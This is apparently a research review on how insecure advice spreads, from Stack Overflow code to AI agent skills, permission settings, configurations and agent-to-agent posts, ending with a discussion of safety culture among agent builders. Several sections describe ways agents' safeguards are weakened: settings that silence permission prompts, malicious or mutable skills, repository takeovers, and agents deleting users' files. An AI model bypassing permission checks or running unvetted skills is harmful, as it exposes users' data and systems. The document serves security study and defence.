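Warnings in the comments under Stack Overflow answers did not stop people from copying insecure code. Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with a security warning turned up in apps more often than those without one, and even the most common snippet had warnings. The warnings are unlikely to have encouraged copying. A popular post attracts both people who copy its code and people who criticize it, and insecure answers with a warning had more views on average (16,534) than those without (10,001).

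Warnings about flawed code on Stack Overflow often come too late to stop people from copying it. Jallow and colleagues examined 29 cases in which a GitHub project had copied flawed code and a Stack Overflow comment had pointed out the flaw. In 17 cases, the comment came an average of 1,060 days after the copying. In the other 12, the comment had been there for an average of 495 days when the code was copied. Those developers may not have read it, or may have thought it didn't apply to them. People who read a warning and decided not to copy the code don't appear in such data, so we can't tell how many copies the comments prevented.

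Stack Overflow comments contain useful knowledge, and *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) used them to help a language model correct insecure code. Human readers have to notice a relevant comment and work out the correction themselves.

Editing the answer should work better, because Stack Overflow shows visitors the latest version. But people rarely correct insecure snippets. Jallow and Bugiel traced 687 of the insecure snippets from Fischer and colleagues' study and found that only nine had been fixed by September 2023. They suggest that few users know enough about encryption to spot the errors. In C and C++, where the flaws are often ordinary programming mistakes, 80.6% of the snippets with a detected weakness had never been edited.

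Later encryption posts were not clearly more secure. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2024) checked 400 posts from a March 2023 copy of the site against 13 security rules and found that 327 (82%) broke at least one. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% of snippets that Fischer and colleagues found insecure, because the newer rules are stricter and reject a common encryption mode that the earlier study accepted in some settings. The 400 posts also include questions, and the people who posted them may have been asking how to fix the flaw.

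Correcting an answer on Stack Overflow doesn't update the copies people have already made. Jallow and colleagues compared 1.5 million snippets with 11,479 popular GitHub projects, using the edit histories of both to see which version a project had copied and whether it had changed the code later. They found copied snippets in 2,824 projects, 2,109 of which had at least one outdated version.

That share is high partly because the researchers had left out snippets that nobody ever edited, and most of the edits had nothing to do with security. After reading the likely cases, they found only 43 projects that lacked a fix for a bug or vulnerability, but these projects were well known, and other developers had copied them in full an average of 1,085 times.

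Jallow and colleagues found no sign that any project had updated its copy after an edit on Stack Overflow. For example, Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, had included code from a Stack Overflow answer since January 2012. A commenter later pointed out that the code could let an attacker read confidential data, and someone corrected the answer in March 2021, but the program still contained the old version when the researchers looked. Crediting the source didn't help much, since 13 of the 43 projects linked to the Stack Overflow page that had the correction.

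### Nudges at the moment of copying

In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to nudge developers before they copied code. A nudge changes how choices appear so that one is easier or more noticeable, without removing the others. They built a modified version of Stack Overflow with a classifier that recognised insecure encryption code.

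When a page contained insecure code, the site showed a warning with links to posts that had similar but secure examples. If the user copied the insecure code anyway, a reminder appeared. Search results also ranked posts with only secure code higher. The links matter because a warning alone doesn't solve the developer's original problem. According to Fischer and colleagues, 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples had a secure alternative on the site that did the same job.

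In the team's experiment, participants attempted two common, error-prone Android security tasks. Those who used the modified site produced significantly more secure solutions than the control group, and their code worked just as often. Participants who used the official documentation in Acar and colleagues' experiment did not achieve both results.

The researchers tested all the changes together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Earlier warnings on Stack Overflow had done little to stop copying, so the links to working alternatives may explain much of the improvement. The method also depends on a classifier that can recognise the flaw, so it would miss kinds of mistakes that nobody has labelled yet. It also wouldn't fix code that developers have already copied.

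### Four conditions for spread

These studies support four conditions under which insecure advice spreads, some much better than others.

Insecure advice on Stack Overflow works immediately. The best evidence is Acar and colleagues' experiment, in which people under time pressure turned to the site and got working code. But speed gives insecure advice an advantage only when the secure solution takes longer. For hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, Fischer and colleagues found secure snippets in 4,012 apps and insecure ones in only 14. Choosing a better hash function often means changing one word in the code, while a proper certificate check takes much more work.

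The harm from insecure code is often hard to see. When Acar and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 80% said they had considered security in the connection task, where the error message was about a certificate. Only 22% said so about the dialling task, where the less secure solution gives the app an unnecessary permission and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Flaws like these can go unnoticed for a long time. In the cases Jallow and colleagues examined, nearly four years passed on average before someone posted a comment about the problem.

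The condition with the weakest support is that developers treat popularity as a sign of quality. Chen and colleagues show that votes are a poor guide to security, but it is less clear how much people rely on them when they copy code. In the 2017 app study, insecure answers in the most copied quarter had an average score of 7.21, only slightly higher than the 6.37 in the least copied quarter. Jallow and colleagues can't settle the question because, when the same code could have come from several posts, they assumed that developers prefer popular ones. The condition is still plausible, since Stack Overflow puts high-scoring answers first and a reader who doesn't know much about security has little else to judge by. An experiment that showed people the same answers with different scores could test it.

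There is strong evidence that corrections to Stack Overflow answers don't reach the projects that copied the code, but this doesn't mean that developers don't care. When Jallow and colleagues told the maintainers of the 43 projects about the flaws, 33 projects fixed them, three were no longer maintained and seven didn't reply. A project that installs a library can get automatic notices of new versions, but these maintainers got no notice that the answer they had copied years earlier had changed.

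## Does insecure advice about agents spread in the same way?

Agent skills spread much as Stack Overflow snippets did. Builders copy them nearly unchanged, often don't change them afterwards and usually miss later updates to the originals. Researchers have measured this directly. For permission settings, whole configurations, chatbot answers and posts that agents write for each other, the evidence shows at most that unsafe material exists, so its spread has to be inferred.

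### Settings that silence permission prompts

A builder tired of permission prompts can copy a command or a line of settings that turns them off. Advice to do this clearly meets two of the four conditions for spread, because the prompts stop immediately and nothing looks wrong until the agent runs a harmful command, which may never happen.

A rule that lets an agent run any Python script gives the agent standing permission to act, which a copied snippet doesn't. An expert can find the flaw in a snippet by reading it, but the rule also covers scripts that nobody has written yet. Fischer and colleagues sorted snippets into secure and insecure by reading them, but researchers can't do that with these rules because the danger also depends on where the agent runs.

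It is much less clear how often builders copy these settings from each other. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public projects with an agent configuration and found that 67 (2.5%) had settings that gave broad permission to run commands. They didn't trace where the settings came from. Many may not be copies, because Claude Code can write such a rule itself when a user chooses "don't ask again". A one-line rule is also as hard to trace as the empty TrustManager, since two people can easily write it independently. A long list of rules in the same unusual order would be better evidence of copying.

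Corrections to advice about agents can reach people more easily than corrections on Stack Overflow, because the vendor decides what a setting does. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored "bypassPermissions", a setting that skips permission checks, in a project's team and local settings files. If someone had copied that line into one of those files, it stopped working when they updated, whether or not they had read a warning. Builders can still turn off most permission prompts in other ways, such as with broad permission rules.

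Copied settings may also do something other than what the builder expects. In Claude Code, "dontAsk" makes the software refuse any action that would need approval, though the name suggests that it lets the agent proceed. Experts misread settings too. Kapner and colleagues first counted rules allowing any use of "find" as dangerous, because that command can run other commands. They removed 62 findings because, according to Claude Code's documentation, such rules don't automatically approve uses of "find" that run other commands. UpGuard's warning about "find" therefore seems to overstate the risk, at least in versions that follow this documentation.

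### Cloned configurations

Builders can also copy a whole configuration from another project. The most common problem Kapner and colleagues found was an unpinned MCP server, where the configuration names a package to run but not its version. This affected 260 of the 2,660 projects (9.8%), or 24.5% of the 1,063 that had MCP configuration. When they also counted broad permissions in settings files and skills, 409 projects (15.4%) had at least one of these problems.

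Leaving out the version is convenient, and the server works just as well at first, but the package can change after someone copies the configuration. If ten projects copy the same unpinned line, all ten can receive the maintainer's fixes, or a malicious version if an attacker takes over the package. Pinning the version prevents unexpected changes, but then somebody has to install the fixes. Kapner and colleagues recommend both pinning and reviewing updates, which is sound advice that takes continuing work.

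The study measures how common these problems are, and their spread between projects is only an inference. Before counting, the team removed 65 duplicates or derived copies, which makes sense for estimating prevalence but discards some of the best evidence of copying. Their scanner found references to missing files in 33.1% of the projects. Some of these references could be left over from another project's configuration, but renaming a folder can also produce them. In a sample of 112 such alerts, an automated check classed 42 as references to files that the agent was supposed to create.

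The sample also over-represents projects that advertise agent tools and excludes those with only an instruction file, so it offers little evidence on how rules in files such as CLAUDE.md spread between projects.

### How builders copy skills

For skills, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched copies to their sources. They collected 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a public registry, all with at least 20 installations by March 2026. They then looked for skills with the same names among 23,199 others in 5,876 GitHub projects, and compared the texts:

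similarity = 2 × length of longest common subsequence / (length of A + length of B)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other characters come between them. Two files of 1,000 characters that share 990 in order have a similarity of 0.99. The team counted a pair as a copy if its similarity was at least 0.1. When two of the researchers read 30 pairs with similarities of only 0.1 to 0.3, they judged 28 to be real copies.

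After leaving out skills unrelated to software engineering, they had 2,462 copies.

| What happened to the copy | Copies | Share of 2,462 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical to the source when adopted (similarity of at least 0.99) | 1,841 | 75% |
| Never changed after adoption | 1,295 | 53% |
| Never changed, although the source did | about 521 | 21% |

In another 689 cases, both the copy and its source changed, and 429 of those copies didn't match the updated source. Altogether, about 950 of the 1,210 copies whose source had changed (79%) did not include the change. Jallow and colleagues found no project that had updated its copy of a Stack Overflow snippet, so copied skills are updated somewhat more often.

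The 79% may be a little high, because a builder who adopted an update but kept some local edits could fall below the 0.99 threshold. The project histories also end in May 2026, so some builders may have updated later. The study misses copies that builders renamed, and it covers skills in general, not insecure ones specifically. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect someone who never checks for updates to check for a security fix, unless the fix attracted publicity.

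Builders who alter a copied skill rarely change how it deals with its user, including whether it asks before merging changes or deleting branches. Only 1.6% of 188 altered copies had such changes. If the original doesn't ask before deleting something, the copy probably won't either. Builders more often changed firm rules about what the agent must or must not do, in 16.5% of altered copies. But three-quarters of all copies were not altered at adoption, so only about 4% of all copies had changes to these rules.

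Scripts also recur across skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,980 scripts from two skill marketplaces in December 2025 and removed 34,956 because they appeared in more than one skill. Some of that repetition comes from marketplaces listing the same skill, so the count overstates how often authors reuse each other's scripts.

Safer habits can spread the same way. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, packaged their security advice as an OpenClaw skill that checks a user's setup and guides repairs. This could help people who would never read a security manual, although they would have to trust one more skill.

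### Popularity without much review

Stack Overflow's votes were a poor guide to security, but they did reflect some readers' opinions, whereas many agent skills have no visible feedback. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examines ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, which grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days. By June 2026, 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment.

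Xiong and Zhang searched the text of each readable skill for signs of 12 kinds of powerful access, such as running commands or reading passwords, and found at least one in 85.06% of them. This figure measures how many skills reviewers would need to check, not how many are dangerous, since even a web address in the text counted as network access.

Without reviews, builders may rely on download counts. The top tenth of listings had 46.93% of all downloads, which could mean that people choose skills that are already popular, or that a few skills are much more useful than the rest. Xiong and Zhang didn't test how users choose.

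Downloads were a poor sign that a skill would stay available. Of the 31,031 skills created by 20 March and still listed in June, 465 had disappeared by July. A randomly chosen skill from those 465 had more downloads than a randomly chosen one that remained about 68% of the time. This doesn't show that popular skills are less safe, because the registry may have removed some and owners may have withdrawn others.

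### How many skills are unsafe?

Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as vulnerable. Their method searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, then had a language model judge each candidate in context. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The method flagged 82.5% of the skills they labelled vulnerable, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged had that label.

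The definition is very broad, covering deliberate theft of passwords, careless code, and patterns that could lead to harm, such as an unpinned dependency. Liu and colleagues say their method can't reliably separate these. Only 5.2% of skills had a pattern they considered a strong sign of malice. The data come from about two months after skills appeared in Claude Code, when marketplaces had done little vetting.

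*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) argues that scanners raise far too many alarms because they examine a skill apart from the project it belongs to. A skill that sends files to a server may look suspicious on its own but make sense in a backup tool. The team sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged and compared 2,887 of them with the surrounding projects' documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

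This is good evidence of false alarms about malice, but it doesn't show that only 0.52% of skills are unsafe. The sample contained only flagged skills, and it excluded ClawHub, which doesn't link its skills to GitHub projects. A skill remained suspicious only if it fit its project and the project itself looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into a legitimate project could therefore go uncounted, as could a carelessly written skill in any legitimate project.

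The manual check was also small. Two researchers judged all 18 available projects in a random sample to be benign, but the true share of non-benign projects could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level.

The broader definition is more useful for a comparison with Stack Overflow, because most people who posted empty certificate checks there were trying to help. But 26.1% overestimates the share of skills that would put an ordinary user at risk, since many of the patterns are harmless in context.

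### Can registries catch bad skills?

A registry can scan every skill it lists and remove an unsafe one for all future users. This could stop an unsafe skill much earlier than a bad Stack Overflow snippet, which the site couldn't remove from the apps that used it. The scanners aren't yet good enough to do this alone. Holzbauer and colleagues ran 27,111 skills through five scanners. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

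Xiong and Zhang found similar disagreement on ClawHub, where three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. To see which scanners were right, two people read 180 skills without the scanners' results and decided which needed human review.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
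| Static analysis (a search for known code patterns) | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal (a service that combines antivirus tools) | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, so a clean scan is not proof of safety. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would also be a mistake, because it would remove many legitimate ones. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose archived files exactly matched the registry's current version, so they may not hold for newer or frequently edited skills.

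Removing a listing doesn't delete the copies builders have already put in their projects. Those copies are more like old Stack Overflow snippets, and the figures from Gao and colleagues suggest many would stay unchanged.

### Skills that change after approval

A builder may inspect a skill carefully and still run something different later. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration skill that claimed to create animated images but could download and run ransomware. They warn that once a user approves a skill, it can keep broad permissions without further prompts. How long permissions last depends on the product and version. According to Kapner and colleagues, when a Claude Code skill approves tools in advance, that approval ends with the user's next message. This limits how long the skill can use those tools without asking, but not what it does with them before the approval ends.

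Some registries link to skills on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If the owner abandons an account name, someone else may be able to claim it and replace the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two registries that depended on seven repositories open to this takeover. The median skill they checked on one registry, skills.sh, had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent abuse and told the registries. They recommend that registries distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does.

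Code copied from Stack Overflow into an app didn't change when the original page did. A builder who keeps a reviewed copy of a skill is also protected from changes to the original, but misses later fixes.

Those fixes may not help much anyway. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, identified 876 changes to skills on GitHub that were meant to improve security, and ran two scanners before and after each one. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 133 changes (15.2%) but more after 110 (12.5%). The scanner from the security firm Snyk reported fewer after 95 changes (10.8%) and more after 64 (7.3%).

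These figures probably understate the improvement, because a skill with no serious warnings at the start can't improve on this measure and scanners miss many real concerns. However, the increases suggest that authors should test security changes before publishing them, and that an update doesn't guarantee a safer skill.

### Forum advice inside language models

A builder who never visits a forum may still receive its advice from a language model trained on the posts. If the model repeats an insecure answer, the builder sees neither the votes nor the warnings underneath. Old mistakes could plausibly survive the decline of Stack Overflow this way, but the effect is hard to measure. The same insecure code appears in public repositories and tutorials that also go into training data, so finding it in a model's answer doesn't show where the model learned it. A direct test would be to train two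 otherwise identical models, one with the forum posts and one without, and compare their advice.

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested whether forum knowledge can help repair insecure code. Their system, SOSecure, draws on Stack Overflow answers whose comments contain words such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated", including 43,338 answers about Python. After a model writes code, the system searches for answers with similar code, mainly by matching terms such as library names. It then gives the model those answers and their comments, and prompts the model to fix any security flaws.

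The baseline was the same model, GPT-4o mini, reviewing the code without the forum material. Two of the three sets of Python code came from security tests, and the third, LMSys, came from real chatbot conversations.

| Test set | Flaws | Fixed without forum material | Fixed with forum material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM | 53 | 26 (49.1%) | 38 (71.7%) |
| LLMSecEval | 23 | 13 (56.5%) | 21 (91.3%) |
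| LMSys | 240 | 90 (37.5%) | 232 (96.7%) |

In the LMSys set, 188 of the 240 flaws belonged to one class, which includes leaving a web application's debugging mode on, and the system fixed all 188. For the other 52 flaws, the score was 44 with forum material and 22 without, so the benefit doesn't depend on that class alone. Giving the model the name and description of the flaw helped less than forum material, with fix rates of 60% to 70% on the three sets.

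The fix rates may be too high, because a flaw counted as fixed once CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, stopped reporting it. In the paper's opening example, a web application runs any command that a visitor sends. The repaired version handles the command differently and passes the check, but the visitor can still choose which program to run. The model is also old, and newer ones may need less help.

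SOSecure addresses one weakness of Stack Overflow, where many developers copied code despite a warning on the page. The system automatically adds the warning to the model's instructions. The warnings can be wrong. In one discussion, a commenter warned against a dangerous Python function, and the answerer replaced it with another that also has security risks. The model detected this and chose a safer format. But the method needs people to keep posting corrections, and few now do so on Stack Overflow. For advice about agents, it would need a collection that covers permission settings and skills as well as ordinary code.

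### Agents that advise other agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents write both the posts and the replies. Huo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?*, read a random sample of 500 technology posts and found that security and trust was the most common theme, at 27.4%. They also ran a topic model on 4,707 posts from three days in late January 2026, which assigned 203 posts to the security of installing skills and 189 to prompt injection. In one post from the random sample, an agent asked other agents for their "trust checklist" before installing a new skill or tool.

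The 27.4% is far above any share in the studies of human discussion, but it isn't evidence that builders have become more concerned. A language model can write fluently about security because of its training, its assigned personality or the posts it has just read, even if its owner has never thought about the subject. People may also have directed some of the posts, and the data don't identify authors reliably enough to show how many agents were involved. Agents that recommend checking skills also may not do so themselves.

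Compared with 5,211 discussions that people started on GitHub, the posts also contained fewer code examples, error messages, descriptions of the software in use and steps for reproducing a problem. Without those details, neither a person nor another agent can easily tell whether a recommended precaution worked.

Huo and colleagues studied what agents posted, not what other agents did after reading it, so we can't tell from their data whether advice spread. Measuring that would require records of which posts each agent read and whether its settings or actions then changed. Such a study should also cover harmful advice, because an agent that reads public posts is taking in untrusted text.

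Some developers want a more systematic way for agents to share what they learn. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes Skill-Claw, a system that collects records of agents' work from many users. An agent uses the records to improve existing skills or write new ones. The system then tests the changes in users' environments, and the accepted versions go back to a shared repository. This could solve the problem of outdated copies, because a correction would reach everyone who uses the repository. But if the tests missed a dangerous change, it would also reach all of those users, without anyone having to copy it.

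## What can this evidence say about the safety culture of the field?

Builders may pick up attitudes from each other as well as settings and skills, for example about whether it is embarrassing to have no backup or fussy to run an agent in a sandbox. These attitudes are part of safety culture. Researchers developed that idea for power plants and factories, though, and much of it assumes that people have the same employer.

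### Where the idea comes from

The safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Their 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by ...".

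Under this definition, the right amount of care depends on what is at stake, so a developer who skips the sandbox for a throwaway prototype may be taking enough care. Forum posts often don't mention what the agent had access to, which makes it hard to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

The IAEA advisers divide safety culture into two components. Managers provide a framework of policies, training, resources and sanctions, and individuals respond to it, ideally by asking questions, working carefully and sharing information. Attitudes are invisible, so the advisers look for visible signs of them. They expected every organisation to insist that it already did all this, so they wrote more specific questions, such as whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available.

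Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist, had already measured something similar, called safety climate. Judge, Mosher and Simpson's *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate* describes it as employees' shared perceptions of safety practices, policies and procedures. In 1980, Zohar used a 40-item questionnaire to ask workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel how much safe conduct mattered in their company. Employees of the same company tended to give similar answers, and inspectors tended to judge safety programmes more effective at companies with higher scores.

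The inspectors gave Zohar an independent check, which someone who only reads forum posts doesn't have. Even with a good questionnaire, the link between climate scores and actual harm is uncertain. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) found that the scores were related to behaviour, but that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents was less clear than people commonly assumed.

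### A field of strangers

Agent builders have no common management, and nobody trains or disciplines the field as a whole. A Reddit moderator can delete a reply but can't make anyone keep a backup. Open-source projects have a milder version of this problem. *Everyone for Themselves* (2024), a study of open-source contributors' security setups, points out that these projects, unlike companies, can't easily enforce security rules for contributors' computers.

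Zohar's method also needs a group whose members can say what the group expects of them. A freelancer and a bank employee may use the same coding agent, but they have no shared workplace to describe. Even within one organisation, Zohar and Luria (2005) found in *Multilevel model of safety climate* that climate differed between groups, partly because supervisors had discretion, and that the organisation's climate affected behaviour entirely through the group's climate. If that also holds for software, a builder's immediate team probably affects their behaviour more than the mood of a forum does, and an average for the whole field may describe very few of the people in it.

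Agent builders have no common management, but they use many of the same tools. The vendors of those tools decide which actions need approval and what happens when a user does nothing, much as managers set a plant's default procedures. Vendors are therefore the field's closest equivalent to management, and any judgement of its safety culture should include them.

Reading forums has an advantage over asking people directly, because surveys, interviews and focus groups mainly capture the values people profess, according to the paper *Safety Culture Indicators*. Researchers have therefore tried to measure culture without questioning employees. The review *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* found 135 such measures in 35 articles, including language patterns in emails and in employees' online reviews. Forum posts are similar material, but those measures describe identifiable organisations,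 whereas a pseudonymous poster could work anywhere. Unobtrusive measurement is also a young method, as *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* acknowledges.

### What surveys of programmers found

No one seems to have surveyed safety culture among agent builders specifically. The closest group researchers have surveyed is open-source developers, many of whom are volunteers who never meet.

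*A Multi-Discipline Approach for Enhancing Developer Learning in Software Security* (Wen, 2020) reports a survey of 254 participants in open-source projects on GitHub, who rated statements about six aspects of security culture on a scale of 1 to 5. Attitude scored highest, at 4.00, while governance (security experts, policies and their use) scored 3.37 and communication 3.28. About 90% believed security was important to a project's success, but only 56% said it was important to their own work, and 51% felt other members encouraged them to work securely.

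Wen concludes that a key obstacle is the attitude that security is someone else's responsibility. The survey supports this reasonably well, though the thesis has at least one error in its figures, since the table of respondents' experience adds up to 352 people. This attitude may also explain why a forum full of good advice could coexist with poor habits, since people can value security and still expect the project leader or the tool to take care of it.

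A larger survey, *Measuring Secure Coding Practice and Culture* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2023), used answers from 962 programmers to test whether security practices and security culture go together. It counted how many of 12 common security activities each workplace carried out, and compared the count with answers about the workplace's culture. The strongest correlation was 0.48, between the number of activities and how highly respondents thought their team prioritised security. These two measures therefore share only about 23% of their variation (0.48²). Of the few respondents whose workplaces had all 12 activities, 59% spent less than two hours a week on security.

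Two hours may be enough in some jobs. The weak correlations are a reason not to infer safety culture from configuration files. A project may have a strict list of forbidden commands because a client demanded it, and its developers may not think about the list again.

Ryan and colleagues also suggest using how often a team mentions security as a quick test of its culture. This test suits a team better than a forum. Colleagues talk about their work all the time, so a team that never brings up security is probably neglecting it, whereas people visit a troubleshooting site mainly when something has broken.

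*Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (2021) found a wide gap between stated attitudes and visible practice. Maintainers considered security rather important, but only 6.83% of the projects ran security checks in continuous integration, the automated testing of code changes. The study used software to analyse 8,243 projects but confirmed the results by survey for only 67. Some of the others may have checked security in ways the software couldn't detect.

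### Five signs to look for

The IAEA advisers' questions can be adapted to forums and public projects. The table lists five signs and, for each, what would count as evidence for or against a good safety culture.

| Sign | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| People report incidents openly | Builders describe their own mistakes and near misses | Builders hide mistakes, or delete their posts after criticism |
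| Replies examine causes | Readers ask what the agent ran and what it could reach | Readers stop at what the victim did wrong |
| People reward warnings | A warning earns thanks or changes someone's plan | Readers mock the person who gave it |
| Lessons change defaults | A vendor or project changes a setting for everyone | The same loss recurs and draws the same advice |
| Precautions survive time pressure | Builders keep them when a deadline is close | Builders switch them off to finish sooner |

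The number of incident reports is a poor sign of safety culture by itself, because it rises both when people become more open and when agents do more damage. Reports of near misses are more informative. When staff start to report errors that had no apparent consequences, the IAEA advisers consider this an excellent measure of attitudes. The equivalent on Reddit would be a post from someone whose sandbox stopped a deletion, telling others what the agent tried.

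Changes to defaults are the easiest sign to verify, because anyone can compare two versions of a product. The record is mixed. OpenClaw added its screen for pending actions after users complained, but Claude Code was still saving passwords in approvals more than a year after a user first reported the problem.

Forums are least useful for judging time pressure, because people with a deadline in a few hours are unlikely to post. Interviews like those by Salerno and colleagues are better for this.

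### One reply, two readings

An exchange collected by Akhond and colleagues shows how hard the signs are to apply. When a Reddit user reported losing files, someone replied, "You shouldn't have had 30,000 lines of code in something not backed up", and told the user to sync the code to GitHub.

This can be read as sound advice. A copy on GitHub would probably have saved the code, making one takes little effort, and anyone who finds the thread later can follow the suggestion. The blunt wording may also make the advice easier to remember.

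The reply can also be read as blame. The commenter attributes the loss to the victim and doesn't ask which command the agent ran or why the tool allowed it. The IAEA advisers warn against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors. Public scolding is one of the few sanctions a forum has, and it may lead the next person who loses files not to mention it.

The five signs don't settle the matter. The user reported the incident openly, which counts for a good culture, but the reply ignored the cause, which counts against it. We can't tell how other readers received the warning, because Akhond and colleagues quote the reply without its votes. We would need a later check to find out whether the user started making backups or the vendor changed the tool. The quoted reply contains nothing about time pressure.

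Akhond and colleagues labelled the reply as advice to use version control. That was right for their purpose, since their codebook covered precautions and had no label for tone. A study of culture would need labels for tone, and two coders could easily disagree about whether the reply was advice or blame. Neither could know what the writer intended, so arguing about it wouldn't help.

They could instead let a reply count as both advice and blame by answering three separate questions about its wording. Does it name a remedy that a reader could use? Does it fault the victim, either by insulting them or by saying what they should have done before the loss? Does it ask about or explain the cause?

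| Reply | Remedy | Fault | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply about 30,000 lines of code | Yes | Yes | No |
| "you should always run these agents in a VM" | Yes | No | No |
| "Which command did it run just before that?" (invented) | No | No | Yes |
| "Serves you right for trusting a robot" (invented) | No | Yes | No |

The second reply, which mentions a VM (virtual machine), is also real and answered a report of an agent that had tried to delete someone's home folder. It gets no label for fault because it states a general rule, whereas "shouldn't have had" refers to what the victim did. The VM reply could be just as much of a scolding, but the label depends on wording because two people can apply a rule about wording consistently, which they couldn't do with a rule about intentions.

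The coders would try the rule on perhaps 50 replies, revise it where they disagreed, and then measure their agreement on a new batch. The most useful figure would be the share of replies that blame the victim and offer neither a remedy nor a cause. To learn whether such replies discourage reporting, researchers could check whether people who receive them post less often about later incidents than people who receive help.

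### Do public signs predict behaviour?

We found no study that tests whether forum signs like these predict what agent builders do. The closest is about openness in software projects rather than precautions. In *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects*, Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi (2025) tried to use public records to detect psychological safety, the belief that people can speak up and make mistakes without fear of negative consequences.

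The researchers scored each of 60,685 pull requests in 26 GitHub projects from 0 to 9, with one point for each of nine features, such as many comments, an exchange between contributor and reviewer, or a message that tagged someone by name. They then surveyed 57 contributors to the same projects and compared the projects' scores with how safe the contributors said they felt.

The 14 projects with usable answers showed no significant association (ρ = −0.18, p = 0.53). This is only weak evidence that public records are useless, because some projects had just one respondent and five had the highest possible rating. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.65 to +0.4.

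In the survey, contributors who said there was enough discussion to understand feedback and decisions also tended to feel safer (ρ = 0.64). The score may have missed this kind of discussion because it counted comments without judging their content, so a long quarrel could receive as many points as a patient explanation. However, the same people answered both survey questions, and someone who likes a project may rate everything about it highly.

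Even what developers say about their own precautions may not predict how secure their software is. Ryan and colleagues describe a study in which Weir and Hermann surveyed 335 Android developers and scanned one app from each. Apps by developers who claimed to use security assurance techniques were no more secure than the others, though Weir and Hermann thought problems with the scanning tools might have affected the result.

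To test this properly for agents, researchers would have to label the replies in several communities, then check members' actual settings some months later, with their permission. They would also have to account for the fact that careful people may choose careful communities. Until someone does this, the five signs are a reasonable way to describe how builders treat each other in public, but not a measure of how safely they work.

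### Careless, learning or badly equipped?

People who think the field's culture is careless can point to many basic mistakes. Builders lose weeks of work because they had no backup, or run an agent where it can reach a live database. Usage records and survey data make it harder to dismiss these cases as a few unlucky posters. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, respondents who knew of incidents were hastier than those who didn't.

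The main objection is that behaviour that looks careless may be a response to awkward tools. Schein (2014), in a paper for an IAEA meeting, describes doctors who didn't wash their hands often enough despite persuasion and rules. When someone finally asked them why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals then installed easy hand-washing stations. Builders give similar reasons for skipping prompts and sandboxes. Forums also over-represent disasters, so they can't show how common carelessness is.

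Others could see a learning culture. Builders describe embarrassing losses in public, and some of their reports lead to fixes. Strangers reply with usable precautions, giving hobbyists free advice that a company would pay a consultant for. Akhond and colleagues also found widespread mistrust of the tools, which would be surprising if practitioners were indifferent to safety.

But learning requires correcting problems as well as giving advice about them. The IAEA advisers look at whether an organisation takes timely corrective action, and nobody on a forum is responsible for that. If the thousandth person to lose files gets the same reply about backups as the first, the people in the thread may have learned something while the field has not. In Wen's survey, 69% knew where to ask for security advice, but only 35% found it easy to look up specific security information. A community like that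 can help people who already know they have a problem, but it does little for newcomers who are unaware of theirs.

A third view is that forums mainly reveal poor product design. Akhond and colleagues trace seven of their ten problem categories to the software around the model, and it seems unfair to call a user careless if an editor opens a file that the user has put off limits.

The seven-out-of-ten figure is weaker support than it appears. Five of the ten categories cover privacy problems, such as unclear data policies, that have little to do with how carefully anyone runs an agent. More importantly, the classification has categories for system faults and model faults but none for user faults, so it couldn't have shown carelessness even if carelessness had caused half the losses. One post can also involve both a design fault and a careless user, as when a missing backup turns a design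 fault into a disaster.

Poor design can also reflect poor culture. The IAEA advisers include a plant's designers among the people whose culture matters, and a vendor's failure to fix a known leak for a year suggests that safety was not a high priority. Poor design best explains the saved passwords and the ignored file restrictions. It explains less when a user deliberately bypasses every check on a machine full of credentials, although even then an awkward sandbox may be part of the reason.

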